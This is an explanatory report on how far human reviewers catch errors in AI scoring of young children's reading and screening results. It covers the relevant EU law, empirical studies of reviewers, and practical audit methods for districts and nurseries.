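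A reading score is similar to SCHUFA's score, but SCHUFA was an independent company that sold its scores to lenders. An education vendor often processes data on a school's behalf, which would make the school responsible for both the score and the decision. The Court also dealt with contracts, not teaching. Its reasoning should still discourage a school from claiming that the software "only advises" when nearly every placement follows the score automatically, though how much reliance is too much remains unsettled.

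### When a teacher's signature counts

According to guidelines that the data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organization can't avoid Article 22 with token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Suppose two teachers each receive 23 reading labels that determine which children enter a special program. The first presses "approve all" without checking any of them, so the decisions are still solely automated. The second listens to one child's recording, compares it with her own notes and concludes that the label is wrong. She cannot change the result, however, because the municipality places every child below the cut-off in the program, so that decision is also solely automated.

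The third teacher has that power. She looks at the evidence for each child and agrees with the software all 23 times. Her involvement still looks real under the 2018 guidelines, because the labels may all have been right. A lawyer for an unhappy family could argue, in the wording of the SCHUFA judgment, that she drew strongly on the score. The guidelines fit this case better, because the score in SCHUFA practically determined the outcome, whereas this teacher would have changed a label if the evidence had pointed the other way. But no judgment of the Court settles this for a classroom, and a signature alone doesn't show which kind of teacher signed.

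Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision that has had a real human review. The system is still high-risk under the AI Act, however, and the provider and the preschool keep all their duties under that law.

### Two tools under these rules

The first tool drafts observation notes. If a teacher dictates what she saw and the program corrects her grammar, the program probably isn't evaluating learning outcomes. Even if it were, it would only be improving a completed human activity, which Article 6(3) allows.

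Whether the program is high-risk is less certain if it turns a term's notes into a report on what a child can do and should learn next. On the Commission's reading, the program isn't high-risk while the report only guides everyday teaching, but it becomes high-risk if its purpose includes deciding whether the child is ready for school. In that case it would also be profiling the child, so no exception would be available.

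According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft would treat a general-purpose tool, such as a chatbot, as high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Data Protection Report explains that an organization that uses AI can also become a provider by creating an AI agent for a high-risk purpose. A preschool that set up a chatbot to sort children into ability levels could therefore take on the duties of a software company.

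The second tool ranks children by risk. A municipality might feed it language scores and teachers' checklists for 400 four-year-olds, then give the 40 with the highest predicted risk places in a special education program. This is profiling, so no exception can apply. The European Commission also lists AI that recommends special education placements, including the level of support, among its examples of high-risk systems. From December 2027, a new product of this kind would need everything in the table above, including a fundamental rights assessment by the municipality.

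The vendor's case that the ranking is not high-risk looks weak, even if the ranking only suggests which children a teacher should read with on Tuesdays. The vendor could compare it to the progress-tracking platforms that the Commission's draft excludes from the high-risk category, but the same draft gives extra reading support for a pupil with dyslexia as an example of a high-risk recommendation.

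Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, already applies. Suppose a program ranks 400 children for places, and a specialist examines each of the top 40 and can remove any of them. She is meaningfully involved in those 40 decisions, but the program excluded the other 360 children without anyone reviewing them. If losing a place significantly affects one of those children, Article 22 covers the decision, even though the specialist reviewed the top 40.

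## Whether reviewers catch wrong scores

A reviewer can have all the authority and evidence that European law requires and still not notice that a score is wrong. Researchers can rarely measure this in real work, because usually nobody knows which scores were wrong. They could at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault caused staff to see some wrong risk scores.

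### The fault at the Allegheny hotline

Hotline staff take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which cases to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records on the children and adults involved. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove a child from home or receive another call about her. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the screen labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

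The fault made some database searches wrongly return zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. The data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

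Staff paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they chose to investigate 58% of the cases that a working model would have labeled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But they did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory and 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. Some of the wrongly labeled families may still have needed a visit for reasons outside the score.

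Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Even when the fault had lowered the removal score by more than 12 points, they investigated high-risk cases about as often as when the mandatory label appeared. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in the 11-to-15 range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

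De-Arteaga and colleagues' analysis and their conversations with county staff suggested several reasons for this. Staff knew what the caller had said. They had access to the original records, which still held the correct history, and time to read them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test these factors separately, and they ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

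It is also unclear how often staff noticed that a score was wrong. Someone who had just heard an alarming call might have ordered an investigation without giving the score much thought. That protects the child, but it doesn't lead anyone to report the fault.

### How far this applies to teachers

Like the hotline staff, a teacher who has taught a child for months has her own evidence to check a score against. The comparison doesn't fit a teacher who receives only a total in the second week of school, or a new teacher who has never scored a reading test.

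The type of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias involve tasks with an answer that people could in principle find out, such as a pilot diagnosing a fault in the cockpit. When the task is to predict what someone will do, studies more often find *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes. The hotline score is a prediction, whereas scoring a reading test means judging whether a child said "three". Teachers may therefore accept wrong scores more readily than the hotline staff did. However, unlike the hotline staff, who could not check a prediction in advance, a teacher can often check a score by playing the recording.

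This study also counts a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have calculated. A correctly calculated score could still be inaccurate for a family.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a newer randomized trial with 4,681 observations, gives more support for combining people and algorithms. Child protection workers had an algorithm's support for some decisions, and access to it reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21%. Discussion notes suggested that the algorithm had turned workers' attention to information that complemented the score. The trial compared decisions made with and without the tool, so it doesn't show how many wrong scores the workers caught.

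### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Green argues that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do this job. In his reading, most of the research suggests that people can't do it reliably.

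Some of his evidence concerns automation bias, which can lead people to miss a problem because the system gave no alert (an *omission* error) or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (a *commission* error). London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

People can also override an algorithm when it is right. US judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies can also backfire. In some studies, explaining the algorithm's output made people trust wrong recommendations more.

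Green accepts in half a sentence that staff at the Allegheny hotline overrode many errors, then cites a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The Allegheny result deserves more weight, because it involved trained staff making real decisions about children. But it comes from one workplace, where staff had unusually good access to other evidence. It shows that oversight can work under favorable conditions, while Green's claim is about what usually happens.

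More fundamentally, he argues that people are badly suited to overseeing algorithms. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This argument applies to a dyslexia risk score, which a teacher can't work out in her head. It applies much less to speech recognition, since schools buy it mainly to save time and an adult who knows a five-year-old may well understand the child's speech better than the software does.

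Green also warns that oversight shifts blame to the person at the bottom of the hierarchy. If a wrong label stays in a child's file, the district can blame the teacher who approved it. He would require agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the justification for public approval. If a vendor says that teachers will catch the errors, a school district could similarly ask how many they caught when somebody checked.

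### What teachers did with wrong AI marks

The largest recent experiment on this question involved 1,339 teachers in Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher one student's work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was already labeled correct or incorrect, so the right mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the 5 to an AI system or a colleague.

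If every teacher had left the mark at 5, the average distance from the right mark would have been 3 points.

| The mark of 5 was | Average distance after review, "colleague" | Average distance after review, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct mark under the AI label, after adjustment for differences between teachers. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The errors that remained after review are more worrying than the label effect that Goulas and colleagues emphasize. Even with the answers already marked right or wrong, teachers closed about half of the gap to the correct mark when the AI was too harsh and about 40% when it was too lenient.

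Their explanation for the label's effect is less convincing. They suggest that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand because they thought the AI was competent, yet in both scenarios teachers rated the human grader as more able. The experiment also had no group that marked the work without a suggested score, so it can't show how much seeing the 5 moved teachers' own scores toward it.

In a smaller experiment reported in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 raters in Taiwan with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, each from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The AI's scores included 26 planted errors of at least two points. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong but didn't know about the planted errors.

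Reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But disagreeing rarely led them to change anything. They revised their own rating in 21% of cases after a planted error and in 17% after a correct score. Since they already had their own rating, leaving it unchanged was often a sensible way to keep the planted error out.

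The AI sometimes helped the raters. On scores without planted errors, their average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's view. Part of that gain may come from practice, because no group rated the videos a second time without the AI. The researcher who set the reference ratings had also seen the AI's comments. Even careful reviewers can miss mistakes that they don't know enough to recognize. In one biology video, all 12 raters accepted a mistake about when cells copy their DNA, which the AI had spotted.

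Records from ordinary use suggest that many teachers change little. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, analyzed 1,349 pieces of AI-written feedback that 117 teachers reviewed before sending them to students. The teachers left 77.8% unchanged, and 57 teachers never edited any. The drafts they edited were longer on average than the rest, and the edits usually shortened them. Nobody planted errors or counted the mistakes in the drafts, so a teacher who changed nothing may have been careless or may have received good drafts.

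None of these studies tested teachers on assessing young children. The Greek sample included some primary teachers, but they reviewed written schoolwork, and the feedback records came from high school and university courses. A kindergarten teacher who listens to a pupil she knows has advantages that these reviewers lacked, but she may also have 20 other children in the room.

None of the studies isolates the effect of seeing the AI's score first, either. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a trial listed in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry, was designed to help isolate it. The trial randomly assigns school teachers to mark work with or without an AI suggestion, which is sometimes wrong.

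### Errors that reviewers add

A reviewer can also replace a correct score with a wrong one. How often this happens depends partly on how consistently people judge on their own. The Taiwanese raters agreed only moderately before they saw any AI scores (0.38 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement). Specialists who assess young children also disagree with each other. In the Canvas Dx trial, they disagreed on 21% of the children.

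Bias is a separate problem, because errors that always run against the same children don't cancel out. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) refers to a large body of evidence of racial and gender bias in teachers' evaluations of students, and notes that removing names can help with some of it. That works for an essay, but if reviewers hear the child speak, a teacher will recognize her own pupil's voice, and even a stranger may guess the child's background from their accent.

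Review gives such a bias a new way to affect scores. A teacher might listen again when a child she thinks of as bright gets a low score, but accept the same score for a child she expects to struggle. Each decision would look reasonable by itself. Another planned experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI* in the AEA RCT Registry, has teachers mark a student's work under different names to test whether AI help reduces or increases differences in marks based on the name. Studies of this kind don't show how biased teachers are when they rate preschoolers, which a district would need to know before assuming its reviewers are neutral.

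### When review makes results worse

Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of its results wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also spoils a share *f* of the results that were right. Then:

remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The errors that remain after review are the ones the reviewer misses plus the ones she adds. Suppose the AI scores 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 of those errors leaves 40. If she also changes 2% of the 900 correct scores to wrong ones, she adds 18 errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5.8%. If she changes 8% of them, she adds 72, and the error rate rises from 10% to 11.2%.

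An AI error rate of 10% is plausible for some tools. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers judged 10.67% of the AI's assessments of 3,851 student answers to be incorrect. The rate for five-year-olds' speech could be quite different.

The table keeps *d* at 60% and varies the other two numbers.

| AI's error rate | After review, if f = 2% | After review, if f = 8% | Review helps only if f is below |
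|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.5% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 13.4% | 17.6% | 25.7% |

Reviewers have to be more careful when the software is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct scores that they could change to wrong ones. A reviewer who wrongly changes 8% of correct scores would more than double the error rate of a tool that is 96% accurate. But if the same tool is wrong 30% of the time for children with a speech difficulty, she would cut their error rate by almost half. A district could therefore benefit more from having her check only the children whose speech the software is most likely to misrecognize than from having her check everyone.

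The Taiwanese figures show how easily review can fail this test. Suppose that whenever those raters disagreed with the AI, they had changed its score, correcting it if it was a planted error and making it wrong if it had been right. Then *d* would be 44% and *f* 10%, and review would raise an AI error rate of 10% to 14.6%. The raters didn't actually do this, and someone who wrongly doubts a score may check again and keep it. A school could find its own values of *d* and *f* by planting errors among the results its teachers review.

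The formula treats all errors alike, so a school should apply it separately to children a screener wrongly flags and those it wrongly passes. When people review only flagged cases, *d* is zero for the children it wrongly passed. Even when reviewers see those children's results, they may look less closely at a reassuring one. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a study of an undergraduate course, teaching assistants preferred an AI that was too critical because they found false alarms easier to check than missed problems. The hotline staff did catch many scores that were too low, but they had to make a decision on those calls whatever the score.

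### What might help reviewers

One remedy is for reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the score. A teacher could mark a child's recording with the software's marks hidden, then compare the two. Green, who doubts most remedies, considers this one promising because experiments have shown that a preliminary judgment can improve decisions. It also protects against errors the teacher never notices. The Taiwanese raters objected to fewer than half of the planted errors but usually kept their own ratings, so many of the errors had no effect on the final result.

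This method requires the teacher to do the marking that the school bought the software to avoid, so it makes more sense for a sample, or for children with unusual speech, than for a whole class. A quicker version is possible when AI writes the feedback. On the platform that Borchers and colleagues studied, teachers first labeled each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the AI then wrote a draft to fit that label.

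*Access to the original evidence* seems necessary, judging by the hotline, where staff could check faulty scores against the records. But access isn't enough, because teachers in the Greek experiment had everything they needed on the page and still left much of the error uncorrected. An explanation from the software is also a poor substitute for the evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that if the hotline's software had displayed the data behind each score, staff might have spotted the false zeros, or might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

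The results on training depend on what people learn. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that warnings could reduce a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify, and the raters in Taiwan missed most of the planted errors despite instructions to verify the AI's scores. Practice in scoring children without the software may be more useful than a warning, since the hotline staff had that experience. General confidence with technology is no substitute for such practice. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks only among teachers who rated their technological skills highly, though comparisons between such subgroups are uncertain.

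Schools can also make it as easy to change a score as to accept it. At the hotline, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label but not to follow it. If a teacher must write a paragraph to change a score but can accept it with one click, she has a reason to accept it even when she has doubts. Requiring a short written reason for either choice would remove that difference.

*Protected time* has the least direct evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research linking time pressure to over-reliance on software, and the hotline staff had time to read the records. None of the experiments with teachers varied how much time the teachers had. Teachers in the Greek survey had a simple task and no class waiting for them, and the whole survey typically took about seven minutes, but they still left large errors uncorrected.

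## How to audit human review

A school that gives its reviewers evidence and time still has to find out whether they catch errors. As proof, it usually has a signature or a count of the AI results they changed.

### Why signatures and override rates prove little

A teacher's signature on a result doesn't show whether she checked it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a similar problem in hiring. A manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because an automated process gave a low score. In preschool screening, a teacher is more likely to approve a result with a quick click when the child passes.

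*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This holds only over many results. If software gets 4% of results wrong at random, there is about a 39% chance that a class of 23 children, with one result each, will have no errors, and a perfect reviewer would then change nothing. There is practically no chance that 500 results will contain no errors, so a reviewer who has changed none of them has almost certainly missed something.

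A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. Suppose the software gets 60 of 1,000 results wrong, and two reviewers each check all 1,000 and change 40. If one corrects 40 errors and the other changes 40 correct results to wrong ones, both have an override rate of 4%, but the first leaves 20 errors and the second leaves 100. The number of complaints is also a poor measure, because parents may not know how to complain or may worry about the consequences.

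To learn more, an auditor has to see what the reviewer did, or get the right answer from another source.

### Logs of what the reviewer opened and changed

The school first decides what the software should record: its original output and version number, when the reviewer opened the result, whether she played the recording, what she changed and why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers for a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. The auditor then draws a random sample of reviews, including approvals, reads the reasons and checks whether each correction reached the child's file. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could alter outcomes.

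Logs are good evidence that a review did not happen, but poor evidence that one did. If a teacher approved 23 labels in two minutes and opened no recordings, she did not listen to them. But a recording can play while she helps another child, and if she knows that someone measures playing time, she may let every file run to the end. A ten-second approval may still be reasonable if she heard the child read that morning, which she can explain in her written reason.

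Schools may have to ask vendors for logs that show whether anyone played a recording, because the automatic logs that EU law requires need not include this.

### Blind rescoring by a second person

In blind rescoring, the auditor randomly selects results that a reviewer has already handled, and a second trained person marks the original recordings without seeing the AI's marks or the reviewer's decisions. The auditor then compares all three sets of marks answer by answer, and a third person settles disagreements. If the second marker disagrees with both the AI and the reviewer, the reviewer may have missed an error. If the second marker agrees with the AI but not with the reviewer, the reviewer may have changed a correct mark to a wrong one.

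Texas runs a similar check on written answers from third grade upward. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, software scored about 9.7 million answers, and roughly 10% went at random to human raters who could not see its scores. A second person also read some of these answers, which showed how closely people agreed. The software's agreement with the raters, measured by weighted kappa, could be at most 0.10 below the raters' agreement with each other. State officials received daily reports. The check followed the procedures of the software's vendor, Cambium Assessment, so it was not an independent audit. It tested the software rather than a reviewer, but a district could use the same design to check its reviewers.

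A high average agreement rate can hide serious scoring errors. Massachusetts discovered in 2025 that AI had wrongly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, although people also scored 10% of the essays as a check. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), and a district official re-rated one essay from zero to six out of seven. A random 10% would have included about 140 of the wrong scores, which should be enough to reveal the problem, although the official suggested that 10% might be too few. The check may have missed the problem because 140 errors among 75,000 essays lower the agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. An auditor should therefore look at each large disagreement separately.

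Rescoring only disputed results doesn't give an error rate. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 85% of about 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted came back with higher scores. Statewide, nearly 6,200 of more than 3 million reading tests (about 0.2%) had gained points. The 85% figure probably overstates the problem because districts tend to submit tests they expect to improve, while the 0.2% figure probably understates it because most tests were never submitted. Scores also couldn't go down on appeal, so rescoring couldn't reveal any that were too high.

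A Texas judge observed that rescoring shows whether a person and the software agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is a serious problem with essays and a smaller one with letter sounds, which usually have a right answer, though two reviewers who don't know a child may both mishear the child's accent.

### Errors planted in a test set

English exam boards check their examiners with a method called *seeding*. Senior examiners agree on the right marks for some real answers, and the board mixes these into an examiner's work without identifying them. Seeded answers usually make up about 5% of the work, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016). The student receives the agreed mark, so the test does not harm the student.

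To test how people review AI scores, a school has to plant wrong scores, which is riskier. A false "at risk" label in a child's real record could reach her parents or her next teacher. The school should use a separate test set instead:

1. It collects recordings from families who have agreed to this use, removes the names and creates fictional pupils in a training account.
2. Two trained people agree the right marks.
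3. Someone changes a minority of the AI's scores, making some too high and others too low, and leaves the rest correct.
4. Reviewers work through the set with the time and equipment they normally have.
5. The auditor counts the planted errors they corrected and the correct scores they spoiled.

The last step gives the two rates that determine whether review reduces errors or adds to them. The vendor must keep the test set out of its training data, or the software could learn from the planted mistakes.

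A small set of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 15 of 20, or 75%, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. That is enough to distinguish her from someone who isn't looking, but not to rank her against a colleague who caught 13. The result also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. Rhead and colleagues note that perfect agreement on a seed, a pre-marked response used to check markers, may only mean that the student left the answer blank.

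Seeding works in exams partly because examiners don't know the students. A teacher would spot a fictional pupil in her class of 20, so she has to know that she is being tested. She will probably be more careful than usual, so the school should treat her result as an upper limit on her normal performance. A district specialist who reviews hundreds of unfamiliar children could be given seeded cases without warning, as long as the fictional pupils never enter the real records.

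When an examiner gives a seed a very different mark from the one already agreed, the board may stop her from marking while it retrains her, and may correct her earlier work, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). A school should also correct a teacher's earlier reviews, because retraining her in March won't help a child whose wrong score she approved in October.

### Comparison with later, fuller evaluations

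An auditor can't use any of these methods to determine why a frightened child was silent on a recording. Someone has to evaluate her more fully to find out whether she had a reading difficulty.

To compare the reviewer with the AI, the district keeps the original AI result and the reviewer's decision. Some months later, a specialist evaluates the child without seeing either, and the auditor counts the difficulties that the AI and the reviewer each missed. The auditor also checks whether the reviewer was right to dismiss any difficulty the AI had flagged.

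The main danger is overestimating the screener's sensitivity, because flagged children are more likely to get an evaluation. In the screening example, 100 of 1,000 children have a difficulty and the software flags 80 of them. Suppose specialists evaluate everyone flagged, plus 30 children who passed but whose parents or teachers were worried, and 8 of those 30 have a difficulty. The district then knows of 88 children with difficulties and calculates the sensitivity as 80/88, or 91%, when it is really 80%. To avoid this, the district has to offer evaluations to a random sample of the children who passed, which is expensive and needs their parents' consent.

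Time also makes the comparison harder to interpret. A child who was rightly flagged in kindergarten may read well by second grade because the extra lessons worked, and her flag will look like a false positive. The vendor may also have replaced the software by then.

### How many records to recheck

The screener passed 740 children, including 20 it should have flagged. If an auditor draws 100 of their records at random, the chance that the first does not belong to a missed child is 720/740. If it does not, the chance for the second is 719/739, and so on. Multiplying the 100 fractions gives about a 5% chance that the sample includes none of the 20, and therefore about a 95% chance that it includes at least one.

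| Passed records rechecked | Chance of including a missed child | Hours, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 4 |
| 50 | 76% | 8 |
| 100 | 95% | 17 |
| 150 | 99% | 25 |

This assumes that the person rechecking a record would recognize the child's difficulty. If she recognizes only half of the missed children she sees, the chance of finding one in 100 records drops to about 75%, and she would need to recheck about 200 records to get back to 95%.

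A sample of 100 is large enough to detect a problem but not to measure it well. On average it would include 2.7 missed children. If it included one, the district would estimate that the screener had missed 7 children altogether, and if it included five, the estimate would be 37. If it included none, the district could conclude only that the screener was unlikely to have missed more than 20.

Small groups need their own samples. Suppose 40 of the 740 children who passed speak Arabic at home, and 4 of these are among the 20 missed children. The software's miss rate is then 10% for this group, compared with about 2% for the others. A random sample of 100 would include only about five of the Arabic speakers and has a 56% chance of including none of the four who were missed. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to recheck 21 of the 40. Rechecking all 40 would include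 all four and take less than seven hours. The auditor should report this group separately, since adding it to the main sample without adjustment would make the overall miss rate look too high.

### Detecting a change in the model

All these figures describe one version of the software. AIR's *Key Insights From a Scan of AI Tools for K-12 Teachers* (2026) found that existing tools often gain new capabilities, which makes them hard to track. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement on university coursework is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

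A district can detect changes in how the software scores by having it rescore a fixed set of recordings after each update, and also at set times, such as before each testing round, in case an update came without notice. Families have to consent to longer storage, since districts such as Albuquerque now delete ordinary recordings within days. The set should cover different ages, accents and speech difficulties, and include letter sounds as well as passages. Two people should agree on the correct marks at the start. The district should also run the set twice on the same version to learn how much the scores vary without an update.

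After a software update, the auditor compares how each answer was marked as well as the total number of errors. If the software marked 40 of 1,000 recorded answers wrongly both before and after the update, the update may still have fixed 25 old errors and introduced 25 new ones, 20 of them for children with speech difficulties. The auditor should also compare the risk labels, because a vendor can move a cut-off without changing how the software recognizes speech.

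The vendor should never keep the recordings, because it could use them to prepare for later audits. But it must let the district submit them, which ordinary testing screens may not allow. In an adaptive test, a changed mark may lead to a question that the child in the recording never answered, so the check works best on separate items.

Texas dealt with a planned change differently. Cambium retrained its software partway through the 2024 tests, then rescored every answer with the new version. That kept scores comparable within the round, but comparing them with earlier rounds would still require a fixed set.

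### What vendors disclose

EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) gives districts little reason to rely on vendors' evidence instead of doing this work themselves. EdReports, which reviews curriculum materials for US schools, examined the public materials of ten providers. Only one provider cited third-party evidence on student outcomes for its AI tool specifically. Two named an independent evaluator of an AI feature, one for a certification on bias and transparency and the other for a rating of learning quality. More often, the research was about an older product and predated the AI.

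All ten providers said in some form that their AI supports teachers and doesn't replace them, but EdReports could not tell whether every product had checks built in. Providers did not always disclose which model a product used. If a product runs on another company's model, an update to that model might change a child's result without the district knowing.

EdReports chose the ten providers to represent different kinds of company, looked only at what they had published, and did not test any products. Some providers may have better evidence that they haven't made public. Before signing a contract, a district can ask for that evidence and for the right to export logs and run its own test set. New York City's public schools already require vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do, according to Education Week (2026).

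### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center director | Low if she chose the tool or the scores affect her funding | Knows the children, may lack training in testing | A few hours a month | Notes, staff and children |
| District | Moderate, since it often chose the tool | May have assessment specialists | Staff time, shared among schools | Records from many schools, and rights under the contract |
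| State | Higher, unless it required the tool | Testing specialists | High in total, low per child | Can require cooperation, but is far from classrooms |
| Vendor | Lowest | Knows the software best | Low for the school | Full logs and model versions |
| Outside researcher | Highest, if the vendor isn't paying | Can design blind tests | Highest | Needs permission from schools, families and often the vendor |

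For most public preschools and kindergartens, the best compromise seems to be a district audit in which reviewers from one school recheck another's results. The vendor should supply the logs but not choose the sample. An outside researcher could design the test set and repeat the audit every few years, particularly when the district or state has a stake in defending its purchase.

Auditors need the power to get their findings acted on. The ICO's *Human review*, which is not specific to schools, advises organizations to set the sample size and acceptable error rate in advance, report results to senior management and have a fallback if the system performs badly. For example, a district could agree before anyone knows the results, when agreement is easier, to return to teacher-scored tests if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors.

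England already audits a one-to-one reading check for young children, though teachers score it without AI. Under the Standards and Testing Agency's *2026 phonics screening check* (2026), local authorities must monitor 10% of schools. A visitor watches two to ten pupils and checks, among other things, that the room is suitable and that the teacher doesn't encourage a child to try again. Oxfordshire County Council's *Phonics Monitoring Visits* (2026) says the county's early years advisory teachers make these visits unannounced.

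Such a visitor could also notice a muffled microphone or a distracted child. But the agency doesn't expect visitors to score the check alongside the teacher and tells them not to overrule her. The visits therefore show how well schools give the check but not how accurately teachers mark it. For an audit of AI scores, the visitor could mark the child's answers separately and later compare those marks with the software's, without interfering during the assessment.

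State audits can also find errors that AI did not cause, which an audit limited to the AI's work would miss. In one annual review, Texas had experts rescore short typed answers that its automated scoring engine had not graded. The Texas Tribune reports that about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams gained points.

### What a small nursery can manage

A nursery with 20 children can't run a seeding program, and it has too few cases to show how often rare errors occur. But the director can spend an hour a month checking five randomly chosen AI outputs, including some that staff approved without changes, against the original photographs, notes or recordings.

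A director who helped write or approve the five outputs could swap them with a director from another nursery, if the families agree or the records don't identify the children. If twenty nurseries each check five screening passes and pool their results, they have a sample of 100, enough to detect a problem that none of them could see alone.

Testing for changes in a drafting tool is easier still, because it doesn't involve real children. The director writes three short observations of invented children. Every few months, she pastes them into the tool with the same instructions and checks whether the drafts now contain details she never wrote. She should run each observation several times, since a chatbot may give different answers even when it hasn't been updated.
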